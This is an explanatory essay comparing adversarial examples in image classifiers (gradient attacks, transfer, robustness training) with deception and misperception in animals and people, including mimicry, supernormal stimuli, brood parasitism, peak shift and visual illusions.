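# Adversarial vulnerability in humans and the comparison with machine learning

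## How small changes to an input mislead a machine

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that a program labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. This change is called the perturbation. The program then gives the photograph a different label, often with a probability close to certainty. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described and named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

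People usually see the same thing in both photographs. This contrast with machines led researchers to ask whether humans lack the weakness or have a version of it that nobody had looked for. They soon extended the question beyond photographs to older work on mimicry in animals, visual illusions, confidence tricks and obedience. The answer matters to engineers, who might copy whatever protects human vision. It also affects how far people can trust their own judgement of material that a person or machine has optimised to sway them. Calling an answer "wrong" assumes a standard, normally what people would say, and researchers dispute whether human judgement can be that standard when people are the ones being tested.

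### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and outputs a category. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. This input size is common for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and most software then divides by 255, so papers give the size of a perturbation as a fraction such as 4/255.

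The function is a neural network. Its basic unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed "activation function" (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). One popular activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one score per category. A final formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the label.

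Training sets the weights. The software runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. It slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many times over the whole collection of photographs.

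An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and finds the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Changing every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the loss makes the correct label less probable. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct category, and any error counts as success. A targeted attack raises the probability of a category the attacker has chosen, for example so that the model labels an elephant as a clock.

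### The discovery and the explanation from linearity

Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier assign l to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

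Random noise misleads a classifier much less than perturbations chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, but about half of the classifications were still correct. A search for perturbations that cause errors found ones about a sixteenth as large that left no classifications correct.

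Some researchers guessed that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets that lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

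A worked example makes the point. Take a classifier that multiplies each of 150,528 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, with a mixture of signs. The attacker may move each input up or down by 2/255. If the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, all the small effects point the same way, and the score falls by

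(2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8.

If the attacker tosses a coin for each input instead, the effects mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of random signs grows only with the square root of their number, so the score moves by about

(2/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

Both perturbations change every input by the same amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds for "dog", an image with a 99.9% probability of being a dog has a score of about 6.9. The random change leaves the probability at 99.9%, while the worst-case change lowers the score to −4.9 and the probability to below 1%.

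In general, the worst-case shift in the score is ε × m × n, where ε is the change per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The shift grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 inputs, so the same attack would move the score by 0.24.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build deep networks from components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The gradient is therefore a fair guide to the function over a short distance. Their fast gradient sign method uses this to alter an image in a single step. It computes the slope of the loss for each pixel value, keeps only the sign, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. They first tried it on a simple linear model that classifies digits as 3s or 7s, for which the method finds the true worst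 case, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A nonlinear network that classifies all ten digits then misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered ones easily. When the researchers moved an image steadily along the gradient's direction, the wrong answers filled one continuous stretch, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

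The linear account explains well why tiny changes can mislead a network and why random ones do not, but it does not explain what the perturbations consist of. Ilyas and colleagues, whose proposal Veerabadran and colleagues discuss, suggested that networks rely on patterns that predict an object's category in photographs but are not what makes it a dog or a cat. They also suggested that people may be far less sensitive to these patterns. On this view, an adversarial perturbation carries real information about the wrong category, and experiments can test whether people pick up any of it.

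### Budgets, access, transfer and defence

Most papers define an adversarial example more narrowly than "an input designed to mislead". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, requires a natural-looking input that lies very close to a real one. The perturbation budget, which is the largest change that a test permits, defines how close. The maximum norm, or L∞, limits the change to each pixel value separately, so with a budget of 4/255 the attacker may alter every value in the image by up to four brightness steps. The Euclidean norm, or L2, limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The perturbation in the worked example has a maximum norm of 2/255 and a length of about 3.04. An attacker limited only by that length could turn three black pixels white and leave the rest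 of the image unchanged.

Neither measure captures how visible a change is. People may still notice a change that stays within a per-pixel limit, as Veerabadran and colleagues note, but a suitable limit keeps the original content dominant.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target's internal workings, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) used only the network's outputs and found that they could cause errors by changing a single randomly selected pixel or a small set of pixels. The other black-box method is to design the perturbation on a substitute model and then try it on the real target. Attacks on people have to be black-box, since nobody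 can compute the gradient of a human brain.

The substitute route depends on transfer, which means that an attack designed on one system also works on another. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 MNIST digits into two halves, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Perturbations that made the first network misclassify every test digit produced error rates of 26.2% in the second, which was trained on the same half, and 5.9% in the third, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly 40% on average, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused fewer than 3% errors.

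Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks that learn the same task arrive at similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. They reported that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. They acknowledged that similarity did not explain every shared mistake. The same reasoning is a reason to test such images on people, and Veerabadran and colleagues found a small bias in human choices.

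The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers keep generating adversarial examples against the network's current weights and train the network to label them correctly. In Goodfellow's first version, this cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as expected given that the effects of random changes tend to cancel out. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later strengthened the procedure by replacing the single gradient step with several smaller ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks, lists their network at 44.0% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network that correctly labels 94.8% of the unaltered images scores zero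 under the same attacks.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust ImageNet classifier labels 78.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and 62.1% under attack at 4/255, while the best ordinary classifier labels 91.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. On CIFAR-10, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching 75.0% under attack at 8/255.

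Size alone does not protect a model from adversarial attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes attacks on three undefended versions of the vision model DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. On an image-search task, the accuracy score of all three fell below 1.6% under every attack.

### From the retina to IT cortex

The human visual system also works in stages. Light-sensitive cells in the retina convert the image into electrical signals, which travel along the optic nerve to a relay in the thalamus and then to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. Neurons there respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the scene. The signals then pass through areas V2 and V4, whose neurons respond to more complex shapes over larger patches. They finally reach the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate brain's object-recognition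 pathway. Many IT neurons respond to a kind of object, such as a face, across changes in its position and size. Convolutional networks, the type behind most of the early results, take their hierarchy of stages and local connections from this system, and Veerabadran and colleagues call the resemblance between activity in artificial networks and in primate cortex striking. There are also large differences. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and develops in a moving, three-dimensional world. The brain also relies heavily on recurrent processing, in which later stages feed back to earlier ones or a stage feeds back on itself, whereas a standard classifier passes each image through its layers once.

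### What "human vulnerability" may mean

The closest human counterpart of the attack on AlexNet is a small change to an ordinary photograph, within a stated size limit, that shifts people's reports of what it shows toward an answer the experimenter chose. The test needs a control, such as an equally large change without the adversarial pattern, because any degradation of a picture causes some mistakes. The change has to be designed using a model as a substitute for the brain, so a negative result could mean either that people are robust or that the model is a poor substitute.

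Perception can also fail on unusual inputs that are very different from an ordinary photograph. Examples include visual illusions and the exaggerated signals that some animals prefer to natural ones. Machines have this weakness in an extreme form. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, and in 98% of cases it assigned some digit a probability above one half. They eliminated this error through training, but adding a single gradient step to the noise brought it back.

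Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to natural images, so robustness to small perturbations gives no assurance about images further away. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested such images using pairs drawn from four adversarially trained networks. They generated 1,008 controversial stimuli, which are images built so that the two networks in a pair confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched human choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it. The average had to be 50% because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, but the narrow range shows that no network matched people much better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to design the images, agreed with individual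 participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Manipulation of judgement or conduct is different again, because the victim's perception may work perfectly. Someone who pays a forged invoice may read every figure on it correctly. The input may be a message, a page layout or a series of gradually larger requests, so a limit on pixel changes does not apply. There is also no label to check the answer against, so researchers have to define the error another way, such as by what the person would have decided if they had known the relevant facts. Researchers can therefore infer little about whether people can resist a swindler from evidence that altered photographs do not mislead them.

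## From the 1860s: mimicry and exaggerated signals in animals

Biologists were studying how animals mislead one another 150 years before anyone attacked an image classifier. In 1862, after eleven years collecting in the Amazon, the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates described butterflies that closely resembled unrelated, brightly coloured species flying in the same places. The brightly coloured species flew slowly and in the open, yet Bates never saw a bird chase one, so he concluded that they tasted bad. He proposed that the lookalikes were edible but that birds mistook them for the bad-tasting species and left them alone. He explained the resemblance with Darwin's theory of natural selection, published three years earlier. In each generation, he argued, birds ate more of the butterflies whose resemblance was poor.

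Mimicry evolves much like a black-box attack, in that wing patterns vary slightly and predators' decisions determine which ones survive. A mimic is not strictly an adversarial example, however, because no butterfly plans its pattern. The error is also different. A bird that spares a good mimic is confusing two insects that really do look alike, whereas an altered photograph of a dog that fools a model still looks like a dog to people. A closer parallel is an animal that responds strongly to something that hardly resembles the real object.

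### Gull chicks, red rods and beer bottles

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food in response. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed young chicks cardboard heads with patches of various colours on the bill and counted the pecks. In the data he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the result as proof that chicks prefer red.

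Tinbergen had shown the red-patched head more often than the others. He later blamed this for the chicks' failure to prefer it, and adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of the original heads. When they showed red more often, as he had, it was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. Red came first when every head was shown equally often, and the order of the others stayed the same. This confirmed Tinbergen's explanation, which for sixty years had rested on his adjustment of the figures. His later accounts described the design with equal showings, which he never carried out. In a separate essay, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces, ten Cate traced how successive publications drifted from the original data.

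Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that gull chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, meaning an exaggerated or artificial signal that an animal prefers to the natural one. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested a related species with chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. They pecked the striped rod only about a quarter more often than a flat model of an adult's head, averaging 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds compared with 17.1.

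Other trials tested the rod's features separately. When ten chicks could choose between a plain red strip and one with three white stripes, each 3 mm wide, they averaged 1.4 pecks at the plain strip and 16.3 at the striped one. Thickness mattered less. Pecking peaked at rods 3 to 4.5 mm across and declined for thicker ones.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, with the red spot drawn out into a long streak. Ross-Smith's model of that view drew only 16.2 pecks. Chicks did tend to choose food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may trigger a preference that helps them find food. Ross-Smith could not rule out a simpler account, in which the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system is wired. In simulations from the 1990s, simple neural networks developed similar preferences that served no purpose.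 Evolution adjusts an animal's responses only to what its ancestors met, so a strong response to something else can stay hidden until the animal meets it. Of the animal explanations, this one is closest to what happens in an image classifier, whose training also leaves its answers to unfamiliar inputs largely unconstrained.

Such a response can harm the animal. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia (Australian Geographic, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Gwynne and Rentz then set out four bottles on open ground. According to their report, quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, six males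 mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on while ants bit its genitals. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and the reflections from its small bumps. The brewery did not design the bottle to attract beetles, so it was not an attack, but it shows that an animal can have a serious weakness that nobody has set out to exploit.

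### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated signals. An experimenter rewards a pigeon with food for pecking at a light of one colour, but not for pecking at a slightly different colour. When the pigeon later sees a range of colours, it often pecks most at a new one that differs from the unrewarded colour even more than the rewarded colour does. Psychologists call this peak shift. In H. M. Hanson's experiment, published in 1959, the rewarded light had a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm) and the unrewarded light 560 nm. According to *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009), the birds strongly preferred 540 nm to the rewarded colour, but their pecking dropped sharply at 530 nm and below.

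The psychologist Kenneth Spence had supplied an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded colour and weaker at colours further away. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, which is strongest at the unrewarded colour and weakens in the same way. The pigeon's behaviour depends on the difference between the two tendencies. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that both tendencies weaken at the same rate with distance.

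| Wavelength | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 540 nm | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 530 nm | 40 | 11 | 29 |

Moving from 550 to 540 nm reduces attraction by 20 points but restraint by 32, so the peak shifts toward 540 nm. By 530 nm, little restraint remains and attraction is falling quickly.

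A linear classifier trained on the same two colours would also score 540 nm higher than 550 nm, but its score would keep rising at shorter wavelengths because it grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary at 555 nm. If the score is 1 at 550 nm, it is 3 at 540 nm, 5 at 530 nm and 31 at 400 nm. The classifier is therefore far more confident about violet light, which is unlike anything in its training data, than about the colours it was trained on. An attacker can exploit the same property in an image network, and researchers have since used a similar search to find images that over-activate single neurons.

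People can behave either way. In most experiments with simple stimuli such as brightness or pitch, their accuracy keeps rising toward the extremes, as the classifier's would, because they have worked out a rule ("the brighter one goes left") and the extremes fit it best. Livesey and McLaren made the rule hard to find by training 32 people on two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and the other bluer. When they showed a wider range of hues, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the training colours and slightly lower at the ends of the range. As the test went on, this peak disappeared and accuracy rose all the way to the ends. In a second experiment, the early peak was linked to being unable to put the difference between the colours into words. Earlier studies had found peak shift in people's responses to morphed faces and abstract patterns, which are also hard to describe by a rule.

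Peak shift cannot directly explain the behavior of Ross-Smith's chicks, which had learned nothing before the test. Some researchers regard inborn and learned biases as essentially the same, with natural selection shaping the inborn ones as training shapes the learned ones. A bias toward extremes may also do an animal very little harm if extremes are rare. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes cichlid fish that live in empty snail shells. Researchers offered the fish printed replicas, and the most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated ones, whose features lay three standard deviations above the average. Few natural shells are so extreme, and the snails that made them are dead, so nothing evolves to exploit the preference.

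### Cuckoos and their hosts

Cuckoos and the birds that raise them evolve in response to each other. A common cuckoo lays an egg in another bird's nest, and soon after hatching the cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs and young. Hosts that reject odd-looking eggs leave more offspring. This favours cuckoos whose eggs match the host's, which then favours hosts that notice smaller differences. Adversarial training has a similar structure, but a successful attack during training does not harm the network.

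Egg mimicry and rejection have evolved much further in some species than in others. The black cuckoo of southern Africa lays eggs that mimic those of the shrikes it exploits, and the shrikes reject eggs that do not match, according to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. Other cuckoos lay eggs that look nothing like the host's, and the host accepts them. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* gives two explanations for this tolerance: rejection may not have evolved yet in those species, or the host population may have settled at a compromise between losses from raising cuckoos and losses from throwing out its own eggs by mistake.

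The biologist H. Kern Reeve put the second idea into a general form in 1989 with his models of acceptance thresholds. Let *p* be the chance that an odd-looking egg is a cuckoo's, *L* the loss that the host avoids by removing a cuckoo egg, and *C* the cost of removing one of its own. Rejecting the egg pays only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as requiring that *p* exceed *C* / (*C* + *L*).

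A cuckoo usually removes one of the host's eggs when it lays its own, as *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* notes, so a host that laid four eggs has three left to save. Rejecting the cuckoo's egg saves all three, while rejecting one of its own by mistake loses one. The host should therefore reject an egg only when the probability *p* that it is a cuckoo's is above 1/4.

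The probability *p* that an odd egg is a cuckoo's depends on how common cuckoos are. Suppose cuckoos visit 50 of every 1,000 nests, 80% of their eggs look odd, and 5% of the other nests contain an odd host egg. That gives 40 odd cuckoo eggs and about 48 odd host eggs, so *p* is about 46%. Hosts that reject every odd egg save 120 eggs and lose 48. If cuckoos visit only 10 nests in 1,000, *p* falls to about 14%, and rejecting every odd egg saves 24 eggs and loses about 50. Better mimicry has a similar effect. If cuckoos visit 50 nests but only 20% of their eggs look odd, rejection saves 30 eggs and loses 48.

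In the last two cases the host does better to accept an egg that it can see is odd. Noticing smaller differences would not help if the host's own eggs differ from one another just as much. If every host accepts, cuckoos become common enough that rejecting odd eggs is worthwhile again, so a population can settle at a point where hosts always accept some cuckoo eggs. Engineers accept a comparable loss when they make a classifier robust, because it becomes less accurate on unaltered photographs.

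Field evidence mostly supports the model. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, found 361 papers that cited Reeve's article, 45 of which had drawn a hypothesis from it. The results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, agreed partly in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. Honeybees, for instance, admit more strangers to the hive when nectar is plentiful and robbery matters less. Predators attack imperfect copies of the venomous coral snake less often where they are likely to meet the real one. Reeve is a co-author of the review. About three quarters of the tests concerned one of his six models, so the totals are weak evidence about the other five. One prediction that failed was that paper wasps would become stricter with intruders when their nests contained a parasitic wasp. They instead made more errors of both kinds, possibly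 because the parasite was interfering with their ability to recognise nest-mates.

Hosts can also escape part of the trade-off by changing their own eggs. Dixit, Liu and colleagues studied four species of warbler in southern Zambia that the cuckoo finch exploits (*Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, 2026). The eggs of one species, the zitting cisticola, come in six distinct types, which differ in background colour and in the size and darkness of the markings. The researchers swapped one egg in each of 90 cisticola nests for an egg from another nest of the same species. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 of the same type. Overall, the cisticolas accepted 40% of the foreign eggs, compared with about half in the other three species, whose eggs vary wholly or partly along a continuous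 range. The cisticolas also made the fewest mistakes with their own eggs.

A female can ignore smaller differences between eggs without much risk because there are six egg types and her own eggs rarely stray from one of them. A foreign egg is accepted only if it is of her type. The experiment produced too many such matches, in 42% of nests. If the six types were equally common, a match would occur in one nest out of six, and at the observed acceptance rates the birds would accept only about 17% of foreign eggs. In machine learning terms, an attack that works on one cisticola transfers badly to the next. But each bird is still highly vulnerable to cuckoo finch eggs of the right type, which are nearly always accepted.

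### Signals as manipulation

In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that an animal signal evolves because it makes the receiver behave in a way that benefits the sender, whether or not the receiver gains. They were attacking biologists' tendency to describe signals as a way of sharing information. Their second essay, in 1984, paid more attention to the receiver. Animals profit from predicting what others will do, and senders can exploit this "mind-reading" by controlling the cues that receivers rely on. Krebs and Dawkins expected that when the two sides' interests conflict, signals would become loud, repetitive and exaggerated, much like advertising, as receivers grew more resistant. When interests coincide, a quiet signal that takes little energy is enough.

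They also explained that the victim may stay behind in such a contest because selection acts more strongly on the deceiver. Every living cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, while many hosts descend from birds that never met a cuckoo.

The main objection is that receivers would evolve to ignore a signal if responding to it harmed them, so a signal that lasts must benefit receivers on average. The gull's red spot suggests that both sides are partly right. Ross-Smith cites evidence from three gull species that the size and colour of the spot reliably indicate the bird's condition. But *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers artificially enlarged the spot on a yellow-legged gull, its partner doubled its effort in feeding the chicks. The partner was relying on a normally informative cue that the researchers had faked.

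### Human food, media and pornography

Several writers have applied the idea of supernormal stimuli to modern life. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in a popular book that people, unlike other animals, make their own supernormal stimuli, from sweets to video games. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* uses the idea to help explain compulsive use of pornography, and takes its account of Tinbergen's experiments from Barrett. *The ARCH model*, a theoretical paper from 2025, extends the idea to fast food and digital media, which it treats as inputs that make some behavioural "scripts" more likely to run.

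The comparison is plausible for some foods, since a liking for sugar and fat would have helped people when both were scarce. But these applications lack the controlled comparison of the animal experiments. Ross-Smith measured the same response, pecks in 30 seconds, to a natural signal and an artificial one, in chicks with no experience of either. Nobody can name the natural signal that a video game exaggerates, and adults come to any such test with years of learning, advertising and habit. Price and availability, which have nothing to do with inborn preference, also affect how much people consume. Without a measured comparison, the label can be applied to anything popular and doesn't explain why it is popular.

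It is also unclear whether the person has made an error. The beetle apparently mistakes the bottle for a female, whereas someone watching pornography knows that it is a recording. Any mistake would be in choosing to watch, and showing that would require evidence that people regret the choice or are harmed by it. Peak shift is better evidence for a human version of the effect, because experimenters can control what people have learned and then measure how far their preference moves. In Livesey and McLaren's experiment, however, the shift faded within a single session as people saw more of the range of stimuli.

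## From the 1860s: visual illusions in people and machines

Peak shift in people can fade within a single session, but many visual illusions persist however well the viewer knows them. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz offered an explanation in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics*, which he completed in 1867. According to Patton's *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, he compared a nerve fibre to an insulated telegraph wire that carries only the strength of its own signal. The signals from the eye therefore do not determine an object's size or distance, and the brain has to infer them from experience. Helmholtz called this unconscious inference. The result resembles a conclusion, but the viewer reaches it involuntarily and without noticing.

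As a boy in Potsdam, Helmholtz saw people standing in a church tower, took them for dolls and asked his mother to reach up and get them. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, retells the story and sets out a similar inference as a syllogism. Light usually comes from above, so a dot shaded on its upper part is nearly always hollow. This dot is shaded on its upper part, so it is hollow. If the viewer turns the page upside down, the same dot looks like a bump. The rule is reliable in sunlight but fails on a printed page, where the shading is only ink. Gigerenzer regards such errors as an unavoidable consequence of going beyond the information given.

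### A line that looks too long

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described an illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. One line has ordinary arrowheads on its ends, and the other has fins that spread outward beyond its ends. The line with the spreading fins looks longer.

The psychologist Richard Gregory explained the Müller-Lyer illusion as an inference about depth. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from the street. When two objects cast images of equal length on the retina, as these lines do, the farther one must be larger, so the brain would see the "far" line as longer. But *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging* notes that the illusion persists when the fins are replaced by squares or dots, which do not look like corners. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone,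 2025) adds evidence that it occurs in other senses, in several kinds of animal, and in people born blind who later gained sight. In rival theories, the brain averages the line's length with that of the whole figure, or misplaces the line's ends. Several mechanisms may be at work at once.

Amir and Firestone mainly dispute the idea that people learn the illusion from their surroundings. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues reported that it was strong among students in Illinois but weak or absent in some other societies, and proposed that people acquire it by living among right-angled buildings. Amir and Firestone consider this almost certainly false. They cite older data that do not fit, including W. H. R. Rivers's 1905 finding that two forest peoples in India experienced the illusion more strongly than the English did. The wider dispute is still open, since tests in Britain, the United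 States and rural Namibia have found large differences in how people see other figures. If illusions are learned, a figure that misleads one viewer may not mislead another who has had different experiences.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle among small circles looks larger than an identical one among large circles. In *The relation between cognitive-perceptual schizotypal traits and the Ebbinghaus size-illusion*, people who adjusted one circle to match the other were wrong by 20% on average. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, asked 107 students to pick the larger of two circles. The circles differed in size by 2% to 18%, and the surrounding circles biased the students towards the smaller one. Asked to go by their first impression, the students were right 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from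 guessing. Without the surrounding circles, people can detect a 2% difference.

### Why a faint rhombus drifts off course

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned Helmholtz's idea into a calculation. One of their examples is a thin, slanted rhombus that slides horizontally across a screen. At high contrast people see it move horizontally, but at low contrast it seems to move diagonally. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally in both cases.

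A straight edge looks the same as it slides along its own length, so a cell that views only a small part of it can register only movement at right angles to the edge. The brain has to combine information from several edges to recover the true motion. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they give good information about movement across the shape's width but poor information about movement along its length.

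The model makes two assumptions: measurements contain random error, which matters more at low contrast, and slow movement is more common than fast. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the probability of the measurement at each possible speed (the likelihood) by the probability of that speed before any measurement (the prior). If both follow a bell curve and the prior is centred on zero, the best estimate of speed in one direction is

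estimate = measurement × *P*² / (*P*² + *N*²),

where *P* is the spread of speeds that the observer expects and *N* is the spread of the measurement errors.

Suppose *P* is 10 degrees of visual angle per second and a striped pattern drifts past at 10. At high contrast, with *N* = 1, the estimate is 10 × 100/101 = 9.9. If the contrast drops to a fifth, *N* rises to 5 and the estimate falls to 10 × 100/125 = 8. People do see faint patterns move more slowly, and Weiss and colleagues mention that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

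In this example, the thin rhombus slants at 45 degrees and moves to the right at a speed of 10. Its motion has two components, 7.07 across its length and 7.07 along it. The error sizes in the table are invented, and each measurement is assumed to be correct on average.

| Contrast | *N* across | Estimate across | *N* along | Estimate along | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 7.06 | 2 | 6.80 | 1° from horizontal |
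| Low | 2 | 6.80 | 10 | 3.54 | 18° from horizontal |

At low contrast, the preference for slowness halves the perceived lengthwise movement of the thin rhombus but barely reduces its crosswise movement, so the rhombus seems to veer. The sides of a square, the extreme case of a fat rhombus, provide equally good information about movement in both directions. Both estimates therefore shrink in the same proportion, and the square looks slower but still seems to move in the same direction.

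The preference for slowness makes the observer wrong about fast, faint objects but more accurate overall. If speeds really follow the expected bell curve, it reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 5 to 4.5 when *N* is 5, and from 10 to 7.1 when *N* is 10.

The model reproduced the main pattern in six sets of published results with one adjustable number, the ratio of noise to prior. Weiss and colleagues tuned that number by hand for each experiment, but no setting made the model predict that people would see the motion of thin rhombuses more accurately than that of fat ones. The researchers had no direct evidence for the prior. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, describe later work that estimated the prior from people's answers. People favoured slow speeds, but they gave fast ones more weight than a bell curve would, and they differed from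 one another. It is hard to check whether this preference matches the real world, because speeds on the retina also depend on how the eyes, head and body move.

*But Still It Moves* (2020) disputes where the bias comes from. It attributes the bias to a relationship between speed and contrast in natural images, and argues that a visual system can acquire the bias without learning how often things move slowly. MotionNet, an artificial network, showed the bias because its units differed in their baseline activity. In both accounts, the bias comes from knowledge that works well in ordinary scenes.

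### Are illusions adversarial examples?

Müller-Lyer drew his figure on purpose, which satisfies part of the definition, but nobody designed the illusion that the sun sinks below a still horizon, one of Helmholtz's examples. Even the drawn figures came from observation and trial and error rather than from a calculation like an attacker's.

Illusions are also more general than most attacks. Fins that spread outward from the ends of almost any line make it look longer, whereas the perturbations that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches were calculated separately for each photograph. The nearest machine equivalent is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images.

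Visual illusions change the image far more than typical adversarial perturbations do. Black fins on white paper change the pixels they cover by all 255 brightness steps, while a typical test on a network allows a change of 4 or 8. Only the experiments with optimised perturbations, which began in 2018, have tested people under a comparable limit. But illusions cause smaller errors. Someone who sees a circle as 20% too large still recognises it as a circle, and the illusion reverses their answer in a comparison only when the two things are nearly equal.

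A visual illusion can persist even after the viewer learns that it is one. People who have watched someone measure the Müller-Lyer lines still see one as longer, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from this in 1983 that vision must work in isolation from belief. They can nevertheless cut a plank to the right length by relying on the measurement instead of how it looks. An ordinary image classifier has no separate measurement or judgment that it can use to correct its first answer.

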